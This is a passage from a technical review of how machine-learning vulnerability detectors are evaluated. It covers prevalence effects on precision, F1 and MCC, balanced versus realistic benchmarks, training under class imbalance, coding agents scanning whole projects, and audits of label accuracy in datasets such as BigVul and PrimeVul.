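so it depends on prevalence both directly and through b. For the 90%/10% detector it is 0.80 on a balanced set, 0.54 at a prevalence of 6%, 0.35 at 2% and 0.23 at 1 in 128. Chicco and colleagues favour MCC when all the detectors run on the same data, because it is high only if recall, precision and their counterparts for the negative class are all high. They advise against using it across datasets. In one of their examples, a classifier that is right about 70% of each class scores 0.4 on a balanced set, and a better one that is right about 80% of each class scores 0.3 on a set with 5% positives. A reader comparing the two publications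 would pick the worse classifier. An example in *Mind your prevalence!* is odder still. A model's recall and its accuracy on negatives both rise, and its MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.38, because the second sample contains 90% positives instead of 60%. For comparisons between datasets, Chicco and colleagues recommend r − f, which contains no prevalence term.

The Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) more closely matches how teams use detectors. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with the PrimeVul dataset. VD-S is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag no more than 0.5% of safe functions, so lower is better. The miss rate is computed only over vulnerable functions and the false-positive rate only over safe ones, so changing the share of vulnerable code does not change VD-S if the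 samples are otherwise alike.

A model with a relatively high F1 can still miss most vulnerable functions when its false-alarm rate is capped at 0.5%. Under that cap, CodeBERT, trained and tested on BigVul, missed 82% of the vulnerable functions, despite an F1 of 63% and an accuracy of 96%. StarCoder2, a larger model, had the highest F1 of the five models tested on BigVul, at 68%, but missed 69%. CodeGen2.5 had a slightly lower F1 of 67% but missed the fewest, 62%. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested the same five models on PrimeVul, each missed between 89% and 92%.

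Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5% cap is a choice, and it is not strict enough for every codebase. If 1 in 128 functions is vulnerable, a detector that caught every vulnerable function at that cap would still have a precision of only about 61%. VD-S also requires a numerical score for each function, which a language model that only answers yes or no does not provide. A team has to set the threshold before seeing new code, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that researchers who pick thresholds on the test data get over-optimistic results.

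### Can a balanced test stand in for a realistic one?

The same arithmetic supports a defence of balanced tests. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the share of vulnerable functions, so researchers can measure them on whatever mixture is convenient, then use the formula to calculate the precision to expect at any project's prevalence. On this view, a test set with 127 safe functions for each vulnerable one is unnecessary, because the low precision at the bottom of the first table can be calculated from a balanced result.

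The calculation is sound. Siblini and colleagues apply it directly to the counts by multiplying the false positives by a weight that corrects for the difference in proportions. The weight is 127 when going from a balanced test set to one where 1 in 128 functions is vulnerable. The detector in the first section, with 60 true positives and 20 false positives on 100 functions of each class, had a precision of 75%. At 1 in 128 its precision would be 60 / (60 + 127 × 20), or 2.3%. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with a more laborious method, which repeatedly deletes samples at random to reach the desired proportions, scores each resulting test set and averages the scores. On credit-card transactions with 0.17% fraud, the two methods gave nearly the same PR-AUC for a range of chosen proportions.

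The calculation can also change the ranking of detectors without any new data. Suppose a second detector finds only 60% of the vulnerable functions but flags just 1% of the safe ones. On a balanced set, its F1 is 75% and the first detector's is 90%. At a prevalence of 2%, its F1 is 57% and the first detector's is 26%. The first detector has the higher F1 only where more than about 15% of the functions are vulnerable. The same thing happens with detectors of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates their precision for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. A combination of several detectors would have a precision of 13% and a single detector 57%, because the combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

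This method can separate the effect of prevalence from other causes of a published fall in scores. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on BigVul and reported an F1 of 68% when they tested it on BigVul and 3% when they tested it on PrimeVul. Some drop was inevitable because PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, a prevalence of 2.7%. If BigVul's prevalence is 6%, the reported accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 68% and a false positive rate of about 2%. At PrimeVul's prevalence, those rates would give an F1 of about 57%. Prevalence doesn't explain the rest of the fall, from 57% to 3%. The PrimeVul figures imply that the model flagged only 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions, a recall of under 2%.

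But the defence works only if the two rates carry over from the balanced test to the code in use. For that, the safe functions in the test must resemble those the detector will be run on, and the ones selected for a balanced set often don't.

PrimeVul provides a direct check, because Ding and colleagues scored the same models on the full test set and on a balanced one. The balanced set has 564 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, each at least 80% identical to the original. UniXcoder, another code model, flagged 14% of the vulnerable functions in the balanced set and 13% of the repaired ones. With those rates and a prevalence of 2.7%, the formula predicts a precision of under 3%, no better than flagging functions at random. On the full test set, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the model flagged 111 vulnerable functions and about 230 safe ones, a precision of 33%. Its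 recall was similar on the two sets, at 14% on the balanced set and 16% on the full one. But its false positive rate was 13% on the repaired functions and only 0.9% on the safe functions in the full set, because ordinary functions are much easier to tell from vulnerable ones than repaired functions are.

Here the balanced test made the detector look worse than it was, but a balanced test can also make a detector look better than it is. When Nguyen and colleagues added ordinary Linux commits to a near-balanced test of commits that introduce or fix vulnerabilities, average ROC-AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for detectors trained on the near-balanced data. Changing the proportion of vulnerable commits doesn't by itself change ROC-AUC, so the ordinary commits must have been harder for these detectors to tell from vulnerable ones. Precision also fell on the whole projects in Real-Vul. At a prevalence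 of around 1%, precision falls even if a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, so only those rates can show whether anything else contributed.

Recall has to carry over as well, and it did not when Farmer and colleagues held out entire projects.

The remaining input, prevalence, is uncertain for real software because nobody has found all the flaws. When false alarms greatly outnumber hits, precision is roughly proportional to prevalence, so an estimate twice the true value makes precision look nearly twice as high as it is. The practical answer is to calculate precision for several plausible prevalences. Medical imaging has the same difficulty, and *ESR Essentials* recommends checking whether a study's prevalence matches that of the target population before relying on precision or F1. Papers that introduce balanced benchmarks could make these calculations easy by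 reporting recall and the false positive rate. Reporting the whole ROC curve would also let a team try stricter thresholds.

### How many functions are enough

Even a perfectly representative sample of safe functions may be too small. If a detector raises no false alarms on 200 safe functions, its measured false positive rate is zero, and the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But a detector that flags 1.5% of safe functions has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects in drug trials. When an event does not occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which is 1.5% for n = 200. At a prevalence of 1 in 128, a detector with 90% recall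 and a false positive rate of 1.5% would have a precision of about 32%, or about two false alarms for every real finding. The test result is therefore compatible with any precision from about 32% to 100%.

At that prevalence, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.7% to reach 50% precision. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 420 safe functions with no false alarms, and considerably more if there are one or two. VD-S, which caps the false positive rate at 0.5%, is also unreliable on small sets. With 200 safe functions, the cap allows one false alarm, so the whole score depends on the rating of the second-highest-rated safe function. With PrimeVul's 25,216 safe functions, the cap allows 126 false alarms, and the threshold is much more stable.

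A small balanced test can show that a detector is unusable, even though it cannot show that one is good enough. If a detector flags 20 of 200 safe functions, its true false positive rate probably lies between about 7% and 15%. With 90% recall, its precision would then be between 4% and 10% when 1 in 128 functions is vulnerable, and even 10% is too low for most teams.

A benchmark with realistic proportions has to be large. If it has 200 vulnerable functions, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about four points, it must contain 20,000 functions at 1% prevalence, 25,600 at 1 in 128 and 100,000 at Guo and colleagues' figure of 1 in 500. Small transformers can classify that many functions cheaply, but large language models cost more to run. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on the balanced part of PrimeVul because of the expense. Collecting enough vulnerable functions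 can be even harder. The dataset has only 29 from Pidgin, so a random split that puts a fifth of them in the test set leaves about six there.

For most purposes, the best mixture lies between the two. The 200 vulnerable functions give a usable estimate of recall, and a few thousand safe ones, drawn at random from the projects in question, are enough to measure a false positive rate of 1% or less. Researchers can then use the formula to adjust the scores for the real share of vulnerable code. This gives them most of the information in a full-scale test for a fraction of the work, provided that the random safe functions really are safe.

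Researchers who only want to know how many warnings are real can skip the safe functions and check just the warnings. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) did this for tools that scan whole projects.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* sampled up to 300 reports for each tool and project, 6,442 in all, and calculated precision with a 95% confidence interval. This measures precision at the project's true prevalence of vulnerable code, even when that prevalence is unknown. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judged whether each report described a real vulnerability, so the results are only as reliable as its judgement. The method gives no estimate of recall, because nobody examines the code that the tools did not flag.

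## Scanning every function in a project

Researchers can estimate both precision and recall by running a detector on every function of a project whose past vulnerabilities are on record. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues built the Real-Vul dataset for this purpose and published it in 2024. It grew out of Arumugam's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Evaluating Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection Models on Realistic Datasets*. Arumugam tested two detectors on an earlier version of the dataset and found that their scores depended heavily on the ratio of vulnerable to other samples in the test set.

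### Ten whole codebases

The Waterloo team took the ten projects with the most known vulnerabilities in BigVul, which supply 73% of BigVul's vulnerable samples.

| Project | Functions | Known vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 153,057 | 3,137 | 2.0% |
| Linux | 91,392 | 1,477 | 1.6% |
| QEMU | 7,739 | 82 | 1.1% |
| FFmpeg | 7,071 | 85 | 1.2% |
| PHP | 3,613 | 104 | 2.9% |
| krb5 | 3,151 | 106 | 3.4% |
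| OpenSSL | 2,568 | 110 | 4.3% |
| ImageMagick | 1,401 | 201 | 14.3% |
| tcpdump | 612 | 140 | 22.9% |
| JasPer | 315 | 86 | 27.3% |
| All ten | 270,919 | 5,528 | 2.0% |

Chromium and Linux contain 90% of the functions. Because the table adds up many years of repairs, more than a quarter of the functions in JasPer, an image library, count as vulnerable.

For each project, the team sorted the vulnerable functions by repair date and put the oldest 80% in the training set and the newest 20% in the test set, for totals of 4,418 and 1,110 functions. The team then took two snapshots of each codebase, one just after the last repair in the training period and one just after the last repair in the test period, and extracted every function. These functions are the "uncertain" samples, which are presumed safe.

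Datasets built from fix commits can label the same function as both safe and vulnerable. Suppose a commit repairs function B and leaves its neighbour A untouched. The dataset then records A as safe. If a later commit repairs a flaw that A had all along, the dataset records the same text again as vulnerable. The team found that 15% of the vulnerable samples in the ReVeal dataset also appeared there as safe. For Real-Vul, it computed a fingerprint of each function's text and removed every presumed-safe function that matched a known vulnerable one. This makes the training labels cleaner than they could have been at the time, because the matching also removes functions whose flaws were discovered only later.

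### Four detectors on Real-Vul

The team tested LineVul and three graph networks, ReVeal, DeepWukong and IVDetect. DeepWukong classifies slices of a program, while IVDetect classifies functions. The team repeated each detector's original experiment, then ran the trained models on Real-Vul. DeepWukong had been trained on SARD, a collection of artificial test programs, so the team retrained it on BigVul before testing it on Real-Vul.

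The last column below was calculated for this report. For each vulnerable sample, a detector with recall r and precision P makes 1 − r misses and r(1 − P)/P false alarms. The prevalence is the overall error rate (1 minus accuracy) divided by the sum of these two numbers, and the false positive rate follows from it. For LineVul on BigVul, the calculation uses BigVul's known prevalence instead.

| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
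|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | SARD | 87% | 98% | 93% | 2% |
| DeepWukong (retrained) | Real-Vul | 1% | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| LineVul | BigVul | 96% | 84% | 90% | 0.2% |
| LineVul | Real-Vul | 1% | 90% | 2% | 11% |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 29% | 59% | 38% | 16% |
| ReVeal | Real-Vul | 10% | 80% | 17% | 11% |
| IVDetect | Its own | 39% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| IVDetect | Real-Vul | 2% | 84% | 2% | 15% |

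(IVDetect's printed F1 of 24% is half of what its precision and recall give.)

Precision fell for all four detectors, but recall rose for three of them. Going by the calculated rates, ReVeal flagged a larger share of the vulnerable samples and a smaller share of the others on Real-Vul than on its own data, so its precision fell only because vulnerable samples were rarer. IVDetect's recall rose by much more than its false positive rate. DeepWukong and LineVul got worse at telling vulnerable samples from the others.

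The table also makes ReVeal look ten times as precise as LineVul on Real-Vul, although their false positive rates are about the same. The models classify different units, with DeepWukong using slices, LineVul using chunks of text, and ReVeal and IVDetect using graphs. The printed scores imply that about 1.5% of ReVeal's test samples were vulnerable, compared with 0.12% of LineVul's. If only 0.12% of ReVeal's samples had been vulnerable, its precision would also have been about 1%.

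### How much of LineVul's fall is arithmetic

BigVul has about 1,600 safe functions for every 100 vulnerable ones. LineVul has a recall of 84%, so it finds 84 of the 100. Its precision is 96%, so it also wrongly flags about 3.5 of the safe functions, or 0.2% of them.

The Waterloo team counts 913,249 presumed-safe functions in the Real-Vul test set, so the 1,110 vulnerable ones make up 0.12% of it. LineVul raised false alarms on 114,629 of the presumed-safe functions, or 12.6%, which is nearly 60 times its rate on BigVul. (The 11% in the table comes from the rounded accuracy.) At its BigVul rates, LineVul would have found about 930 of the vulnerable functions and raised about 2,000 false alarms, for a precision of 32% and an F1 of 46%. The lower prevalence therefore accounts for the fall in precision from 96% to 32%, and the higher false positive rate accounts for the further fall to 1%.

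This division depends on the starting score, and another team got a much lower one. In *Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained LineVul on 20 random splits of BigVul. Its average F1 was 0.5%, which rose to 41% when they duplicated vulnerable training samples until the classes were equal. The second version's precision of 46% and recall of 37% imply a false positive rate of 2.7%. At Real-Vul's prevalence, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 1.6%, so the lower prevalence alone would explain nearly the whole fall. A third version, trained after deleting safe samples, flagged 72% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and about 23% of the safe ones. Both rates are worse than those of the LineVul that the Waterloo team ran on Real-Vul.

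Ding and colleagues report an F1 of 63% for CodeBERT, the model LineVul is built on, which puts it between the two results. The same architecture scores from 0.5% to 90% on BigVul, and until someone explains why, it remains uncertain how much of the fall comes from a weaker detector.

### Totals that do not match

Some of the figures in the Real-Vul paper also contradict each other. The ten projects in the first table have about 265,000 presumed-safe functions, but the text gives 1,682,713 for training and testing together. The team also reports 81,351 test samples for Chromium and 47,181 for Linux. The other eight projects have only 26,470 functions in total, so on this count the whole test set has between about 129,000 and 155,000. The figure of 1,682,713 may include functions that appear in both copies of a codebase, but the team does not explain the difference.

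The two counts lead to very different false positive rates for LineVul:

| | Printed score | With 913,249 presumed-safe functions | With about 142,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | n/a | 12.6% | about 81% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% | about 20% |
| Lowest possible ROC-AUC | 58% | 79% | about 17% |
| Precision expected at BigVul's rates | n/a | 32% | about 75% |

The printed accuracy matches the larger count, but the printed ROC-AUC is possible only with the smaller one. The larger count gives a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 12.6%. Because a ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate grows, recall would stay at or above 90% over the remaining 87.4% of the axis. The area would then be at least 0.90 × 0.874, or about 79%, which is higher than the printed value. The team's analysis by project also supports the smaller count, with false positive rates of 85% to 87%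 for Chromium and 79% to 85% for Linux. If the smaller count is right, LineVul flagged nearly every function and could hardly distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones, and the change in prevalence explains even less of the fall.

The safest conclusion is that LineVul's precision on whole codebases was about 1%, because this figure follows from the number of false alarms and is the same for both counts.

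### Flaws nobody has reported yet

Some of the "false alarms" may be real flaws that nobody has found. Suppose the test code contained 5,528 undiscovered vulnerable functions, as many as are known in the entire dataset, and LineVul flagged them all. The number of false alarms would drop by only 5%, but precision would rise from 0.9% to 5.6%. Undiscovered flaws can therefore greatly change precision while having little effect on the false positive rate.

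Labelling the samples "uncertain" can affect how a detector is trained, though not how it is scored. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is Enough*, trained a detector called PILOT on functions known to be vulnerable and on unlabelled ones, an approach known as positive and unlabelled learning. PILOT uses CodeBERT's numerical representation of code to measure how far each unlabelled function is from the most similar vulnerable ones. It treats the most distant functions as safe and trains on them. It then repeatedly labels the remaining functions it is most confident about, giving less weight to those added later.

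On three datasets, PILOT's F1 was 3 to 19 points higher than that of other methods for learning from incomplete labels. With ordinary labels, it scored 1 to 12 points higher than existing vulnerability detectors. The team also used its predictions to find 23 wrong labels in the FFmpeg and QEMU data and confirmed them by hand.

The method assumes that the known vulnerable functions are a random sample of all vulnerable ones. Real projects probably violate it, since people examine some code more closely and find some types of flaw more easily. The Waterloo team itself took a high count of known vulnerabilities as a sign that people had put effort into looking for them.

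### Class proportions in the training data

Training usually minimises the average error over all samples, so the ratio of safe to vulnerable functions in the training data matters. With 300 safe functions for each vulnerable one, a model can make that average very small while getting most of the vulnerable ones wrong. Real-Vul's training set has 174 presumed-safe functions per vulnerable one, and models trained at that ratio learned almost nothing. LineVul and DeepWukong had an accuracy of 99% and a recall of 0%. In a second run, the researchers deleted presumed-safe training samples at random until the classes were equal. In a third, they balanced the classes by adding copies of vulnerable functions with "dead code" inserted, which doesn't affect what the program does. All three runs used the same kind of realistic test data.

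| F1 on Real-Vul after training on | DeepWukong | LineVul | ReVeal | IVDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Balanced by deletion | 2% | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Balanced with dead-code copies | 7% | 46% | 38% | 16% |

Dead code raised LineVul's precision from 11% to 37% and lowered its recall from 99% to 65%. The Waterloo team had suspected that LineVul relied too much on particular words in the code, but its statistical test of that idea found no significant difference.

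LineVul's result after deletion is doubtful because the reported figures conflict. A recall of 99% and a precision of 11% at a prevalence of 0.12% would mean a false positive rate of only 1%, which would make LineVul an excellent detector despite its F1 of 20%. But the team reports a ROC-AUC of 51%, barely better than chance, and says LineVul flags a large proportion of the samples, which is impossible with an accuracy of 99% when so few are vulnerable.

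The team also fine-tuned two language models, CodeLlama and Mixtral, which reached F1 scores of 42% and 46%, respectively. The printed scores imply that 12% to 13% of the test samples were vulnerable, about a hundred times the share in LineVul's test, so these F1 scores are not comparable with LineVul's.

Guo and colleagues compared remedies for imbalance on nine sets of C functions. Three were near-balanced sets from FFmpeg and QEMU, and the other six came from single projects with between 8 and about 300 safe functions per vulnerable one. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and its relative GraphCodeBERT, which also receives information on how data moves through the function. They tried seven remedies:

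- Three change the training data, by deleting safe functions, duplicating vulnerable ones, or adding copies of vulnerable ones with renamed variables.
- Three change how training counts errors. Mean false error averages the errors of each class separately and adds the two averages. Class-balanced loss gives samples of the rarer class more weight. Focal loss gives less weight to samples the model already gets right: a sample to which it gives a 90% probability of the correct answer keeps 1% of its weight, and one at 20% keeps 64%.
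- The last, threshold-moving, leaves training alone and picks the decision threshold that works best on the validation set.

The table shows results for the FFmpeg set with 26 safe functions per vulnerable one. Its test set has 33 vulnerable functions, the most of the six imbalanced sets.

| Remedy | CodeBERT precision | CodeBERT recall | CodeBERT F1 | GraphCodeBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 36% | 52% | 60% |
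| Delete safe functions | 3% | 3% | 3% | 37% |
| Duplicate vulnerable functions | 76% | 48% | 59% | 69% |
| Renamed copies | 65% | 52% | 58% | 63% |
| Threshold-moving | 100% | 36% | 53% | 57% |
| Mean false error | 34% | 73% | 47% | 42% |
| Class-balanced loss | 39% | 73% | 51% | 29% |
| Focal loss | 90% | 55% | 68% | 62% |

Across all the sets, Guo and colleagues recommend focal loss for precision, mean false error or class-balanced loss for recall, and random duplication for F1. Duplication raised F1 in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset they tried and lowered it in 4, so it is a reasonable default but doesn't always help. Deletion did worst overall, partly because it left very little training data. For Pidgin, at most 24 vulnerable functions and an equal number of safe ones remained.

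Four of the test sets contain only five to nine vulnerable functions, and each result comes from a single random seed. GraphCodeBERT's recall on Pidgin rose from 60% to 80% after duplication because it found one more vulnerable function. CodeBERT's precision on Pidgin was 100%, with no false alarms in roughly 1,300 safe functions. By the rule of three, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.23%, which would lower its precision to about 47%.

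The results also give little support to the idea that imbalance is the main cause of poor scores. With no correction for imbalance, CodeBERT's F1 was 92% on the media player VLC, with 142 safe functions per vulnerable one, and 43% on the nearly balanced mixture of FFmpeg and QEMU.

Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence. They trained four detectors on three datasets, using seven sampling treatments and 20 random splits for each pairing, for a total of 1,680 training runs. Randomly duplicating code samples gave the best F1 in seven of the eight pairings of a detector with an imbalanced dataset, and deleting samples generally gave the best recall. Balancing the code itself worked better than balancing the model's internal representations of it.

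The models' ROC-AUC scores help show whether balancing makes a model better at separating the classes or only makes it flag more functions. On BigVul, LineVul and IVDetect had failed to learn from the imbalanced data, and duplication raised LineVul's ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.75 and IVDetect's from 0.46 to 0.77. Devign and ReVeal had already learned something, and their ROC-AUC barely changed (0.70 to 0.70 and 0.68 to 0.66). Their higher recall came mainly from flagging more functions, which a lower threshold would also have achieved.

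Balancing also did not ensure that the models relied on the vulnerable code. Yang and colleagues used explanation tools to find the part of each correctly flagged function that most influenced the model's answer. After balancing by duplication, that part was within the vulnerable lines in 41% of cases for LineVul and 67% for ReVeal.

On Java data too, some models fail when the data is imbalanced and others cope. *Beyond the Data* (Lekeufack Foulefack, Djifack and Marchetto, 2026) used three real-code datasets that are about 12% vulnerable and one synthetic dataset that is 30% vulnerable. When trained on the original proportions, IVDetect appears from its scores to have flagged nothing on two of the real datasets. Combining duplication and deletion raised its average MCC from 0.03 to 0.44, while LineVul's average stayed at 0.63. Deletion alone raised LineVul's recall from 67% to 72% but cut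 its precision from 69% to 50%.

Focal loss is less dependable. It did not improve IVDetect on the three real Java datasets. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) compared five focal loss settings over 30 runs each, found the results sensitive to the settings, and adopted a simple class weighting instead. Nguyen and colleagues also saw no real benefit from focal loss on Linux commits.

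### Newer models on whole projects

Detectors such as LineVul classify each function separately, while a coding agent reports only what it considers a flaw. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tests two such agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside specialised tools and traditional analysers. The researchers first measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities. They then ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including five directories of the Linux kernel, and looked for one type of weakness in each.

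The table covers the C and C++ code. CodeQL and Clang Static Analyzer are traditional analysers, and RepoAudit is a specialised tool that used GPT-5.4 here.

| Tool | Known flaws found, of 110 | Warnings in nine current projects | Share of checked warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 22 | 9% |
| Claude Code | 65 | 54 | 74% |
| RepoAudit | 2 | 453 | 95% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 6,774 | 86% |
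| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 345 | 86% |

Codex raised two false alarms in about nine million lines of code, so a detector can be precise even when vulnerabilities are rare. Claude Code found about as many known flaws as Codex but often reported suspicious code before fully checking whether the flaw could occur. On Java code, Claude Code found more of the 155 known flaws than Codex (127 against 99), but a larger share of its warnings were again false (82% against 32%).

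Codex also judged the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%, so a large error is unlikely. But Codex raised only 22 warnings itself, so a few wrong verdicts on those would change its score considerably.

The recall figures come from published vulnerabilities that the models may have seen in training. Most of the current projects postdate the models' training data, but recall on them is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws they contain.

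Many of the missed flaws involved functions specific to the project. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents overlooked the kernel's own routine for allocating a network message, and so missed that the code never released the memory. When the researchers supplied a list of each project's routines for allocating and releasing memory, recall on such leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

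## How far the labels of real code can be trusted

Every score on real code depends on labels that researchers mostly derive from fix commits. Since 2023 several teams have checked samples of these labels by reading the code or by running it.

### From a commit to a label

The usual method labels every function that a fix commit changes as vulnerable before the fix, and labels the fixed versions and the unchanged functions nearby as safe. Any of these labels can be wrong, and the search for fix commits can also go wrong.

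Some of the commits do not fix a vulnerability. BigVul finds commits by following links from CVE records, but Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that most of these links were wrong for Chromium, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable entries. Even in Devign, whose creators sorted its commits by hand, Ding and colleagues found commits with messages such as "remove ad-hoc leak checking code", which sound relevant but fix no flaw. Fixes without a CVE record are a particular risk. In a manual check of 200 commits reported in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), label accuracy was 92% for a dataset whose fixes all have CVE records and about 80% for one that also includes fixes without them.

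A genuine fix commit often changes more than the flawed code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces one case in zstd, Facebook's compression library. The commit listed as the fix for CVE-2019-11922 changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but only one of those labels is right. Three of the functions only gained logging calls. The fourth, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, wrote to the output buffer without first checking that there was room. Zhang and Chen's system built the library as it was before the fix and compressed a specially designed input into a 192-byte buffer. The function wrote one byte past the end, while the repaired version returned an error.

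In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) counted how often each kind of error occurs. Two researchers read 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul, along with their commits.

| Verdict on 100 "vulnerable" functions | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 47 | 39 | 65 |
| Not vulnerable: the commit was not the right fix | 27 | 13 | 1 |
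| Not vulnerable: changed to fit the repair | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Not vulnerable: unrelated change | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| No decision | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The third row contains functions such as the callers of a repaired function. If the repair adds a buffer-size parameter, every caller must change to supply it, and the dataset then labels the callers vulnerable too.

Other flaws are spread over several functions, none of which is vulnerable alone. Ding and colleagues give an example from QEMU, where an attacker could cause a denial of service through repeated calls to a function that receives messages. One of the functions changed in the fix just shifts some values, and auditors disagree about whether to label such a function vulnerable.

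The "safe" labels are less certain still, because even a repaired function may have a second flaw. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions in VulSpot, a dataset of more than 500,000 functions. In the C and C++ part, 9% of the repaired versions needed another patch for a later CVE.

Tests on commits instead of functions also require researchers to trace each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. The usual methods, known as SZZ, use the version-control history of the changed lines. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) warns that these methods can identify the wrong commit when that history is complex. Developers' own records can be more precise, but they cover only some projects and are often incomplete.

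### PrimeVul's stricter rules

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to avoid most of these errors without labelling everything by hand. They merged the security commits in BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, CVEfixes and CrossVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then labelled an old version of a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules:

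- Under the rule called OneFunc, it is the only function that the security commit changed.
- Under the rule called NVDCheck, the description in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds expert analysis to CVE records, names the function. It also qualifies if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function there.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The zstd commit fails the OneFunc rule because it changes four functions, so PrimeVul would omit the commit's one real flaw unless the NVD description identified the right function.

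Ouchebara and Dupont try to avoid discarding so much data by giving each vulnerable label in VulSpot a confidence tier. The highest tier requires a commit that changed a single function or a CVE description that names the function, which is close to PrimeVul's rules. The lower tiers accept weaker evidence, such as a mention in the commit message. Users can therefore choose between more functions and more reliable labels. About 81% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions are in the top tier. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited the tiers, so the accuracy of the lower ones is unknown.

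### How many "vulnerable" labels are right

To check their labelling rules, Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. They read the code before and after the commit, the CVE record and any discussion among the developers. Three people voted on each function in every dataset except SVEN. The team judged 24% of the labels correct in Devign, 94% in SVEN (a small collection that its creators had labelled by hand), 86% under the OneFunc rule and 92% under the NVDCheck rule.

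The PrimeVul paper lists these next to 25% for BigVul and 60% for DiverseVul, two figures from an earlier audit by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*. They sampled 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul. The percentages they report for BigVul are consistent with 8 correct labels out of 32, so the well-known 25% is probably based on only 32 functions.

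Samples of this size leave wide margins of error. If 12 of 50 labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels in the whole dataset runs from about 14% to 37%, and if 43 of 50 are right, it runs from about 74% to 93%. The audit is therefore good evidence that PrimeVul's labels are far more accurate than Devign's, but it is too small to show whether SVEN's are more accurate than PrimeVul's.

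Zhang and Chen audited all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, using an agent running Claude Opus 5.0, a language model from Anthropic. For each function, the agent rebuilt the old code, tried to construct an input that triggers a flaw, and ran the same input on the repaired version. It confirmed a label if the run showed a real defect caused by that function. It could reject a label only if the test had executed the disputed lines with an input aimed at the suspected flaw, and if the source code showed why the function was not at fault. The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost about $60,000. Two of the researchers then reviewed 581 decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. They agreed with 90% to 92% of the confirmations and 93% to 99% of the rejections.

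| Share of "vulnerable" labels that are right | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues, 70 functions each | 80% (69–88) | 54% (43–65) | n/a | n/a |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 and 50 functions | n/a | 25% (13–42) | 60% (46–72) | n/a |
| Ding and colleagues, 50 functions each | 24% (14–37) | n/a | n/a | 86% (74–93) and 92% (81–97) |
| Risse and colleagues, 100 functions each | 47% (38–57) | 39% (30–49) | 65% (55–74) | n/a |
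| Zhang and Chen, all functions | n/a | 40–57% | 56–89% | 92–99% |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In the last row, the lower figure counts only confirmed labels, and the upper figure also includes those the agent could not settle.

The audits broadly agree that somewhat under half of BigVul's labels are correct and that PrimeVul's are much more accurate. They disagree sharply about Devign, where Croft and colleagues found 80% of the labels correct and Ding and colleagues found 24%. The intervals around these figures are too far apart for sampling error to explain the difference. Ding and colleagues attribute most of it to their stricter definition. Croft and colleagues also counted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function or shared a flaw with others. But in Ding and colleagues' own Devign sample, only 18% of the functions shared a flaw with others, and none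 was changed merely to accommodate a fix. Counting that 18% as vulnerable would raise their figure only to 42%. They judged the other 58% irrelevant to security, so the two teams must also have judged many of the same kinds of commit differently.

Studies that check labels by reading code and studies that check them by running it also differ in what they accept as a correct label. Zhang and Chen's agent confirms a label if the function has any real defect, even one unrelated to the listed CVE. Of the 92 BigVul functions decided by both the agent and Risse's team, they disagreed on 21, and in 17 of those the agent confirmed a label that Risse's team had rejected.

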